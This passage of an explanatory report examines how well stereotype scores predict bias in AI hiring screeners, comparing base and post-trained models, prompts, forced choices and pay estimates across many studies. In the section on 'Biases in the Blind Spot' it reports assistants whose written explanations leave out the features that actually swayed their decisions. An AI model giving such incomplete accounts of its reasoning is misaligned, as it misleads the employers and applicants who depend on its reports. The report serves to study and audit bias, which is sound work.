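There is similar evidence in Chinese. In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) tested six models with internet slang, emoji and sarcasm. Zhou warns that a lower bias score for sarcastic text does not mean the model is less biased.

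### What a name signals

Auditors who use names instead of group terms have a further problem, because a name carries information besides race and gender. Ethel and Jayden suggest people of different genders, but also people about seventy years apart in age. Names can also suggest social class, nationality or religion. Some names are much more common in the training text than others, so the model has had more chance to learn associations with them. An auditor who compares a few common white names with a few rare Black ones may be measuring the effect of popularity, which was larger than the effect of race in Bhetwal and colleagues' test.

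Names are also an unreliable guide to race. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) used three language models and seven older tools to guess the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters, then compared the guesses with the voters' self-reported race. With one guessed race per voter, every tool understated the difference between White and Black voters' rates of Democratic registration by 36% to 65%, because each group included people who belonged in the other.

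Similarly, an audit will understate how a model responds to race if the model doesn't associate a supposedly Black name with Black people. Using only very distinctive names solves that problem, but the result may not apply to the many Black applicants whose names carry little information about race. Very distinctive names may also be atypical in other ways. Claude Haiku labelled only about half of the voters, and whether a voter got a label was related to age. An auditor who keeps only the clear cases could end up with groups of different ages without noticing.

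Labels and names give different results. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced nationalities with typical names in ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o's bias score fell from 0.035 to 0.006 and Claude Haiku's from 0.290 to 0.091. The names may have been a weaker signal. Post-training may also have made the models respond differently to explicit labels than to names. In either case, a score from "The Black woman works as a ..." is not a good estimate of how the model responds to a name at the top of a résumé.

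### Averaging over many templates

The best reply to all this is to use more templates. If each wording pushes the score up or down more or less at random, the pushes should mostly cancel out. With *k* templates, the standard error of the average (roughly, how far it is likely to be from the true value) is

standard error = *s* / √*k*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores from different templates. For positive traits, Seshadri and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 35 points. With four rewordings the standard error is about 17 points, so their average of 52.5% does not reveal whether RoBERTa leans towards men or women. Getting it down to five points would take about 48 templates, assuming that they were a fair sample of possible wordings.

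Kirk and colleagues could have tested wordings other than "works as a" without generating more completions, by spreading their 396,000 over fifty templates instead of two.

There is some evidence that adding paraphrased prompts makes bias metrics agree more closely. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, and the correlation between existing metrics rose from 0.3 to 0.90 for gender and from 0.18 to 0.98 for religion. However, they picked the combination of prompts that agreed best, so a new set of paraphrases would probably produce lower correlations. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reworded a question about moral dilemmas for six models and found that the wording changed the size of the bias but not its direction.

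Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people. When the researchers rephrased the items, most of the models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on sexism. An auditor therefore has to vary the format as well as the wording, and should report the spread of the scores.

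### Reliable but not valid

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too much is reliable but not valid, and averaging fifty readings won't correct the error.

A stereotype score can go wrong in the same way. One can think of the score from a single template as

score = what the auditor wants to measure + error common to all the templates + error of this template.

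Averaging over templates reduces only the effect of differences between them. If every template forces a choice between two people, the average still includes the effect of forcing a choice. Marcuzzi and colleagues ran some of their tests with 54 versions of the prompt. When the models reasoned step by step, their results varied less across versions, and their preferences in forced choices were stronger. An auditor who saw only the small variation would have had good reason to trust the result, but asking about each group separately could have produced an equally stable result close to zero.

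Jung and colleagues also checked whether the questionnaires predicted the models' behaviour. They compared the sexism scores with the language of reference letters that the models wrote for men and women, and the racism scores with the neighbourhoods that the models recommended to Black and white users. Both correlations were negative, so models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. The researchers suspect that blunt statements about women trigger the models' safety training and that a request for a letter does not. They used questionnaires rather than template audits and tested only one task for each trait, but writing a reference letter is much closer to hiring than a sentence about a waitress is.

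A bias score can be a fairly good measure of something other than bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A model may do well on BBQ mainly because it is good at understanding the questions. They also report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

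A stereotype score would be valid for hiring if models with higher scores also treated matched applicants more unequally. To test this, an auditor would have to score several models, give each the same résumés under different names, and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by unequal treatment. Trying a hundred paraphrases of "The woman works as a ..." cannot replace that test, because it doesn't measure how the models treat applicants.

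## What happens to hiring bias when a base model is turned into an assistant?

Most employers and vendors use an instruction-tuned model, so an audit of the base model tests an earlier version of the product. Two studies in 2026 gave the same applicants to base models and to the assistants their developers had made from them, then compared the models' choices. In both studies, the assistants were better at telling strong applicants from weak ones, but they also treated some groups more unequally.

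### Ten matched pairs

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 20 instruction-tuned models and 9 base models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with realistic education, grades, work experience and skills. They made eight copies of each candidate's résumé, one for every combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not disabled. A block of personal details stated all three attributes, so the models did not have to infer them from a name.

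Each model then made 70,800 choices between two résumés, answering "1" or "2". The résumés always came from different candidates, who differed in qualifications and often in group as well. The researchers separated these effects with a logistic regression:

log(P(select *i*) / P(select *j*)) = Σ β_d · Δ*d* + δ · Δ*X* + λ · Δ*p*.

Δ*d* is the difference between the two candidates on one characteristic (for gender, 1 if *i* is a woman and *j* a man), Δ*X* represents the differences in their qualifications, and Δ*p* indicates which résumé came first. If the candidates differ only in gender, only the β for gender remains on the right.

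β is the log discrimination ratio, the natural logarithm of the rate at which the model picks one group divided by the rate at which it picks the other. Zero means equal treatment, and a positive number means an advantage for women, Black candidates or disabled candidates, depending on the characteristic. A value of 0.126 for women gives a ratio of e^0.126 ≈ 1.13, so the model picks a woman about 113 times for every 100 times it picks an equally qualified man.

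Ten of the assistants had a base version that the researchers could test. The table gives the averages for these pairs and a candidate's chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical candidate from the other group.

| Group | Log ratio, base | Log ratio, assistant | Chance of winning, base | Chance of winning, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.026 | 0.126 | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black candidates | 0.019 | 0.096 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
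| Disabled candidates | −0.035 | −0.087 | 49.1% | 47.8% |

Post-training increased women's advantage by 396%, Black candidates' advantage by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large mainly because the base models' figures were close to zero. When the assistants choose between one man and one equally qualified woman, men have an impact ratio of about 0.88, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for a real tool would also depend on how many applicants it advances.

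The base models slightly preferred women and Black candidates, although an auditor who had read GPT-2's completions in a template audit might expect them to prefer men and white candidates. In a review of 169 correspondence studies cited by Wang and colleagues, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

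It isn't clear why post-training would help two groups and hurt the third. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Olmo 3's published post-training data. In the safety data, conversations advocating equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. That is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not retrain the model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty went away.

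The penalty also depended on whether the résumé showed work experience. For candidates without experience, the researchers left out the work section, along with the skills it would have described. In the matched assistants, the log ratio for disabled candidates was about −0.09 with experience and −0.17 without it. An auditor who tested only experienced candidates would therefore underestimate the penalty for a disabled school-leaver with no experience by about half.

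### Older applicants

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models from ten developers. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two short profiles, and the model chose whom to interview. The researchers made eight versions of one profile by changing the name, to signal race and gender, and the graduation year, to signal an age under 35 or over 45. They ran each version 20 times, with the altered profile first in half of the runs. A version's callback rate was the share of its runs in which the model chose it.

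Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants. The largest shift was in IBM's Granite 4, where the base version showed no age gap but the assistant chose older applicants 10 points less often than younger ones.

Callbacks rose by an average of 1.5 points for Black names and 1.1 points for women's names when base models were turned into assistants. Without two models, Granite 4 and Google's Gemma 3, the average shift for race is close to zero. The base version of Gemma 3 chose profiles with Black names 7.1 points less often, and its assistant 0.2 points less often. The base version of Granite 4 chose them 6.5 points less often, and its assistant 1 point more often.

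This result for race is much weaker than the one from the matched pairs. The two studies used different models and also indicated race differently. Wang and colleagues' résumés stated the candidate's race, while Bone and colleagues used names. Since résumés seldom state race, the study with names is probably the better guide to ordinary screening, though it doesn't cover disability.

Bone and colleagues also measured how often the models reject the same applicant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the assistants excluded 17.3%. If each model decided by an independent coin toss, about 1% (11/1,024) would be excluded.

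Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, as one would want from better screeners. But the assistants excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones, and qualifications can't explain that difference, because both groups had the same profiles. Each applicant faced only one rival, so these figures don't estimate how many real workers would be excluded. They do suggest that an older applicant rejected by one employer's assistant has a worse chance than expected with the next employer's, even if the two assistants come from different developers.

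### A small gap can mean that the model is guessing

The base models in Wang and colleagues' study hardly responded to qualifications. The regression's pseudo-R² (the measure of fit Kirk and colleagues also used) was about zero for the base models and 0.29 for the assistants. A screener that doesn't distinguish strong candidates from weak ones chooses more or less at random, and so treats all groups alike.

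**Example – a screener that mostly guesses**

A hypothetical screener uses judgement in one decision out of ten and chooses at random in the other nine. When it uses judgement, it picks women over equally qualified men 60% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Across all its decisions, the gap is only 2 points.

The developer then improves the screener so that it uses its judgement in half of its decisions, and the gap rises from 2 points to 10. An auditor would report that the bias had grown fivefold, although the screener's judgement is exactly as lopsided as before.

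In this simple case,

observed gap = share of decisions that are not guesses × gap in those decisions.

Something similar may explain much of the increase in the matched pairs. Post-training raised the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%, which is not far below the increases for women and Black candidates and well above the increase for disabled candidates. One way to allow for guessing is to divide the effect of a characteristic by the effect of a year of work experience. The study's coefficients give these results:

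| Group | Equivalent in work experience, base | Equivalent in work experience, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black candidates | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled candidates | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

By this measure, the advantages for women and Black candidates barely grew, and the disability penalty shrank. The base model's estimates are imprecise. The one for women could plausibly be between about 2 and 4½ months, so the small increase may be noise.

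Both ways of counting are valid. The decisions are what affect applicants, and disabled candidates lose more of them to equally qualified rivals when the employer uses the assistant. But the base models showed little bias in the first table because almost nothing on the résumé affected their choices, so the table is not evidence that they were nearly fair and that post-training made them unfair.

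Bone and colleagues found a similar pattern, with more variation between models. On average, qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for the base models and 16.5% for the assistants. Race, gender and age together explained 1.5% for the base models and 1.6% for the assistants. But some base models could already do the task fairly well. The base versions of Qwen 3.5 and GLM 4 responded strongly to how well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy, while those of Granite 4 and Moonlight hardly responded at all.

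The five base models that responded least to skills had age gaps of 2 points or less, and the gap grew in all five after post-training. Among the five that responded most, the gap grew in three and shrank in two. Ten models are too few to settle whether guessing had hidden some of the age bias in the base models, but this is the pattern one would expect if it had.

The developer of Olmo 3 also released versions from the intermediate stages of training, so Bone and colleagues could see when the change happened. The age gap was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after instruction tuning, and 9.3 in the final assistant. The weight on matching skills rose by about half during instruction tuning. By the final assistant it was 83% higher than in the base model, almost exactly the same percentage increase as the age gap. Instruction tuning seems to have increased the effect of age more than the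 effect of skills, and the later stages seem to have returned the ratio between them to about what it was in the base model.

A base model can respond to a name without being able to use the rest of the profile, so it can show a large racial gap even when it is otherwise guessing. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 responded weakly or not at all to skills, yet both chose profiles with Black names much less often. In both models, the gap nearly disappeared after post-training. A large gap in such a base model is no better than a small one at predicting the assistant's bias.

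The problem is also easy to overlook, because a base model that cannot do the task may still produce answers in the right form. Bone and colleagues restricted the output to the two applicants' names, so even the weakest base model nearly always gave a valid answer, whereas Wang and colleagues had to leave out one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, because it needed too many attempts to produce one. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, a 2023 study, gave multiple-choice survey questions to base models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. The larger models often spread their answers about evenly over the options, whatever the question was. Mistaking this for a balanced opinion would be the same error as mistaking a random choice of applicants for fairness.

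### Audits of assistants alone

Most hiring audits test only assistants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, each of the fourteen models judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced the profiles with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen later models, four showed no significant gap and nine favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B.

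The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women. Among those ten, Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.8 points.

GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all profiles, and its rate for profiles with Black names was 2.12 points lower than for those with white names. That gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. But because the model rejected so few profiles, the same gap means that it rejected profiles with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names.

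*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that the bias reversed direction because developers changed their post-training between 2023 and 2024. The matched pairs make this more believable, since post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates in them. It is still a hypothesis, because the paper tested no base models. The models it did test also differ in size and training text, and only one dates from before 2024.

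GPT-3.5-turbo is a post-trained assistant, so post-training does not always produce a preference for Black applicants. If the hypothesis is right, the result depends on how a particular developer post-trained its model at a particular time. An employer whose vendor switches to a newer assistant could then get a tool with the opposite bias. The researchers consider bias in either direction unacceptable in a hiring screener because both violate equal treatment.

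Post-training also gives an employer a written explanation of each decision, which a base model usually does not provide. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how far employers can trust such explanations. They gave seven assistants 1,336 combinations of a résumé and a job description. A second model proposed features that might influence the decision and rewrote the résumés to add or remove them. The researchers reported a feature as a hidden bias if it significantly changed the decisions but the assistant cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

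Five of the seven assistants had a hidden preference for women, and five had one for Black applicants. Most of these preferences were about 3 to 5 points. One assistant also preferred applicants who spoke Spanish. A recruiter who read the assistants' explanations for signs of discrimination would find little, which is a good reason to compare their decisions on matched résumés instead.

### The case for pretraining

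Some researchers have found serious evidence that a model's biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. If they are right, the base model should be a reasonable place to look for those biases.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment they call cross-tuning. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, repeating the training three times with different random settings. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it.

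Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that had learned from the same instruction data, which is evidence against the instruction data having created the biases. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are close together and far from other groups. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal, but Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had trained showed the same pattern.

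Most of these biases have little to do with discrimination, and the study did not test hiring. It matters more to an auditor that a bias can originate in the base model without being visible there. One test measured belief bias, in which a model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, OLMo's base model scored 0.04 and T5's scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. After the developers' own instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. An auditor who tested only the base models would have found no bias in either, and the base scores ranked the two models in the opposite order from the tuned scores.

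Itzhak and colleagues explain this by distinguishing latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which appears in its answers. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but latent bias is of little use as a warning if an audit of the base model cannot detect it.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotype scores, which are closer to a template audit, across more than 780 saved versions of several models. For each one, they tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" than to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed nearly level. Post-training only slightly changed some types of bias.

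*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also found limited differences in most social-bias scores across five sequences of post-training methods.

These findings do not contradict the hiring studies, because they measure something else. A model can learn to read a résumé and weigh graduation dates while the probability it assigns to a sentence about lazy Italians stays the same. This weakens the argument from a template audit to a hiring tool. The argument requires the association to survive post-training, which it may well do, but the model's hiring decisions can still change.

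Stereotypes do not survive instruction tuning in every test. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about outsiders, but only some of the instruction-tuned models did. An audit of base models would have overstated this bias in many assistants.

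### Associations that direct questions miss

A developer can train an assistant not to agree with stereotypes without removing the associations behind them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested eight assistants, including GPT-4, which had shown little or no bias on standard benchmarks. They adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into categories. The assistant received two names or group labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, and had to write one of the two after each word. The score was

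bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1,

which is 1 if the assistant follows the stereotype every time and 0 if it shows no preference. If Julia gets five home words and two work words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. The researchers found significant stereotypes in 19 of the 21 areas they tested, including race and gender.

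The assistants also made stereotyped decisions, though the effects were weaker. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job.

This seems to conflict with the preference for Black applicants in the newer hiring studies, but the models here were older and the question was different. A tool that decides whether to interview someone for an executive job compares that person with other applicants for that job. GPT-4 had to divide two jobs between two people, which invites stereotypes about who belongs in which job. The result is therefore more relevant to an employer that uses an assistant to direct applicants to vacancies than to one that uses it to screen applicants for a single job.

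Bai and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show where the associations came from. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to compare the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. When the model was asked directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words, the share of biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the assistant. When the model had to match the words itself, a task on which 50% would be neutral, the share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

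The increase may have less to do with race than it seems. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the assistant's figure was 38.5%, so it leaned slightly the other way. When they specified that the words meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test. Apparently, the assistant had treated "black" as a colour, so the training that discourages racial stereotypes did not take effect. The figure for names is more relevant to hiring and agrees better with the recent audits.

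An association that does not appear in an assistant's text can still affect its decisions if something activates it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* identified a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to expertise. In some assistants, this pattern differed between demographic groups even where the text did not. When the researchers shifted Gemma-2-9B's internal activity towards "novice" in a hiring task, the share of candidates it accepted fell from 78.4% to 52.7%. This result does not show that ordinary résumés would produce the same effect, because the researchers intervened directly in the model.

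### If the auditor tests only the base model

An auditor who has only a base model should first check whether it can do the task. The simplest check is to pair candidates who differ greatly in relevant experience and count how often the model picks the more experienced one. If it does so only about half the time, the group gap, large or small, is almost no evidence about an assistant built on the model.

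If the model passes, the auditor should report the effect of group membership next to the effect of a qualification, such as a year of experience. In the matched pairs, this comparison would have predicted the assistants' average advantage for women and Black candidates much better than the raw gap, but it would have overestimated the disability penalty. It is less reliable for a single model. The base version of GLM 4 made good use of skills and had an age gap of 6 points, but the assistant had a gap of 13 points.

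Even a careful audit of the base model therefore cannot establish the size of the assistant's bias, or sometimes even its direction. It can suggest what to test, but finding no gap for a group is not a reason to leave that group out of later tests. An auditor who saw no age gap in the base version of Granite 4 and then stopped testing for age would have missed the largest age shift in Bone and colleagues' study.

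Auditors seldom have a good reason to test only the base model. Bone and colleagues could download the base and post-trained versions of all ten models, and running the same résumés through both takes little extra work. With commercial assistants such as GPT and Claude, outsiders can usually test only the post-trained version.

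## Does a stereotype score predict behaviour when the employer only writes a prompt?

An employer that only writes a prompt leaves the model's weights as the developer released them. If the model has learned to link women with nursing, that link is still there when it processes a résumé. A stereotype score for the model should therefore be more informative about this kind of tool than about any other.

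### The same test with and without a prompt

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) report the strongest evidence for bias transfer. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of four models (two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B) on WinoBias, a pronoun benchmark similar to Winogender. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". In half of them, the pronoun could refer to either person.

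The researchers ran the test on each model in two ways. First the model simply continued the text, as in a template audit. Then it answered a multiple-choice question that offered the two occupations and "Unknown". The measure was the same both times. For each occupation,

selection bias = P(model picks the occupation | male pronoun) − P(model picks the occupation | female pronoun),

so +60 points for "carpenter" means that the model picks the carpenter far more often for "he" than for "she". The researchers then compared the figures for 40 occupations with and without the prompt. The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models.

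That figure compares each assistant with and without the prompt. For Mistral and Falcon, the researchers also tested the base versions, whose biases correlated with the assistants' at 0.99 and 0.98. When both correlations are this high, the base model's biases must correlate with the prompted assistant's at roughly 0.9 or more. On this task, an auditor who had only the base model could have predicted quite accurately which occupations the prompted assistant would link with men.

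Most earlier studies of bias transfer found weak links, but they looked at fine-tuned models and often measured bias differently before and after fine-tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure both times.

*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, tried to raise and lower the bias with instructions. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 27.8% with a neutral prompt. Asking it to promote gender equality lowered this to 25.8%, and asking for an answer that "embraces misogyny and gender bias" raised it to 32.8%. Across all four models and all such instructions, the correlation between prompted and unprompted biases was at least 0.92.

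### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation between two sets of bias scores doesn't measure whether the biases are the same size. If every occupation's bias shrinks to a tenth of what it was, the old and new scores still have a correlation of 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias in either direction fell from 22% without a prompt to 10% with a plain multiple-choice prompt, while the correlation was 0.94. The unprompted test showed which jobs the model linked with men but overstated the strength of those links by a factor of about two.

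Most of the drop came from the ambiguous sentences, where the figure fell from 38% to 17%. The correct answer to those is "Unknown", and the larger model may have been better at using that option. In Llama 3 8B, the prompt barely changed the bias on ambiguous sentences (46% before, 49% after) but cut it from 28% to 7% on the clear ones. A job description and a résumé are more like the clear sentences, because they contain information to base an answer on.

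The correlation may also be high for a rather dull reason. WinoBias has 20 occupations in which most workers are men and 20 in which most are women. Suppose a model gives the male jobs a bias of about +40 points and the female jobs about −40, with a random scatter of 10 points that has nothing in common between the two tests. The correlation is then

40² / (40² + 10²) ≈ 0.94,

even though the first test is useless for predicting which of the 20 male jobs will have the largest bias in the second. The real figures may well agree more closely than that. But a correlation of 0.94 on this list of jobs could mean little more than that the model still separates men's jobs from women's jobs after it gets a prompt.

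Even with fixed weights, the correlation can depend on the prompt. When Sivakumar and colleagues opened the prompt with "All flutists are men, and all drummers are women", the correlation in Llama 3 8B fell from 0.98 to −0.62, although the test contained other occupations. In Llama 3 70B it fell to −0.80, while in Falcon it barely changed, at 0.87. Irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" had no such effect. No employer would put the line about flutists in a screening prompt, but the result shows that a few words can reverse the correlation in some models.

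The biggest limitation is that the model did the same task, working out pronouns, with and without a prompt. The researchers also used questions about people, but neither task involves judging an applicant. The results for those questions were similar, with correlations of at least 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

### Choosing between models

The link between stereotype scores and behaviour disappeared when Lum and colleagues changed the task. They gave three artificial tests to seven instruction-tuned models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. One test used WinoBias. The other two used the model's next-word probabilities after fragments such as "accountant is". One measured how far these were from an equal split between men and women, and the other measured how far they leaned towards men. They then had the models write bedtime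 stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, all about the same 40 occupations, and applied the same three measures to the people in the texts.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the least biased of the three sizes on every artificial test. On three writing tasks, each scored with three measures, it was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons. A size picked at random would have been the least biased in three on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar lack of agreement between the artificial tests and the writing tasks.

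With only nine comparisons, even a test that found the right model half of the time would do this badly about once in eleven tries, if the comparisons were independent, which they are not. The result is good evidence against the test being very accurate, but much weaker evidence against it being mildly useful.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, while Lum and colleagues averaged over occupations and compared models. The two studies therefore address different questions, although they seem to contradict each other.

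**Example – two models and a buyer**

A vendor tests two models without a prompt. Model A's biases are about 20 points in either direction and model B's are about 40, so the vendor chooses A.

The vendor's prompt doubles all of A's biases, from 20 points to 40, and cuts all of B's to a quarter, from 40 points to 10. The correlation between the biases before and after the prompt is 1 in each model, but the vendor has chosen A, which is now the more biased tool.

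Prompting reversed the order of two models in Sivakumar and colleagues' results. Without a prompt, Llama 3 8B was more biased than Falcon, at 36.9% against 29.5%. With a prompt that included a few worked examples, it was slightly less biased, at 25.7% against 27.1%. Llama 3 70B had the lowest bias of the four models throughout, so testing without a prompt would still have identified the least biased model.

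Lum and colleagues' three writing tasks also gave inconsistent results. Writing bedtime stories is a realistic use of a model, but the stories were still a poor guide to the profiles it wrote, so the problem is not only that sentences like "accountant is" are artificial. There is no obvious reason to expect the stories or the profiles to be a better guide to how the model screens applicants.

### From occupations to applicants

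A 2025 experiment allows a rough check of whether the pattern across occupations also appears in hiring decisions. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 AI assistants a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The experiment covered 70 professions and produced about 30,700 valid decisions. The assistants included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

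The assistants chose women more often in professions that employ more women. The correlation was 0.48, so women's share of the workforce accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in choices between professions (0.48² ≈ 0.23). Rozado compared the choices with workforce figures, not stereotype scores, but the two are usually similar.

The direction of the bias did not carry over to the assistants, which chose women 56.9% of the time overall and more often than men in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. A stereotype score would have correctly ranked carpentry as one of the worst jobs for women relative to the others, but it would have wrongly suggested that women lose to equally qualified men there.

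### One applicant at a time, or two at once

Rozado also had the assistants grade each CV by itself, from 1 to 10. Women's grades were higher by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, which is negligible, and no single model showed a significant difference. But when the same assistants chose between the same CVs, they picked women 56.9% of the time and men 43.1%. This gives men an impact ratio of 43.1 / 56.9 ≈ 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold. In a choice between two people, the ratio drops below 0.8 once one group wins more than 55.6% of the time.

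Yes-or-no screening tends to hide a slight preference, because both applicants usually get the same answer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gemma 4 31B gave the two applicants different answers in only 547 of the 24,024 pairs with Black and white names. Its preference for Black names was 0.67 percentage points over all the pairs, but it favoured the Black applicant in about 65% of those 547.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested what happens when a model can declare a tie between résumés. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in an additional-information section that hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or at none. Nine open models compared versions with and without this section. When the models had to choose, comparisons with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39,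 which would look like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs.

Chen and Xiao regard the 0.39 as an artefact because, under forced choice, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first and also tended to prefer the fuller one. That seems right as a description of what the models had learned about the applicants, which was nearly nothing. But an employer with one interview to offer has to choose, and if its tool doesn't allow ties, the artefact determines who gets the interview. The audit should therefore allow ties if and only if the tool does.

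The order of the candidates affected the choice more than their gender did, as in Bhetwal and colleagues' test with pairs of first names. The AI assistants Rozado tested chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models chose the first significantly more often than the second. The models in *Can AI Judge You?* chose the second more often, so an auditor cannot assume which position a model will favour.

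Rozado's figures correspond to odds of 1.32 in favour of the woman and 1.74 in favour of the first candidate. If the two effects multiply, an auditor who always listed the woman first would see women win with odds of 1.32 × 1.74 ≈ 2.3, or 70% of the time. One who always listed the man first would see women win with odds of 1.32 / 1.74 ≈ 0.76, or 43% of the time. Using the same models and CVs, the first auditor would report a strong bias against men and the second a bias against women.

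*Can AI Judge You?* reports that Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage also found that ties and order preferences rivalled the demographic effects.

### Hiring, pay and dismissal

Changing the question can reverse the gender gap. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, three questions about the same 120 résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as more qualified, but most offered women less pay. Asking the models to give a reason with their answer made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

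Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap with 2,484 résumés. They gave each résumé a male and a female identity from each of six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. When the prompt told the models to base the estimate only on the name, the gap widened in eight of the ten, even though the models still received the whole résumé. With Mistral as the recruiter, it grew from about $2,100 to $4,800.

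The gender gap also seems to depend on whether being chosen helps or harms the person. In Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), 20 models picked women 56.4% of the time for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage, but 48.7% of the time for harms such as a layoff or an eviction. The order of the candidates also mattered much less for harms. The scenarios differed in other ways too, which may explain some of these differences. Still, a vendor could get different results by asking "Whom should we reject?" instead of "Whom should we interview?", and an audit of one question would not cover the other.

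A tool that ranks applicants and then suggests a starting salary could favour women in the ranking and men in the salary, and a single stereotype score cannot predict both.

### What the employer adds to the prompt

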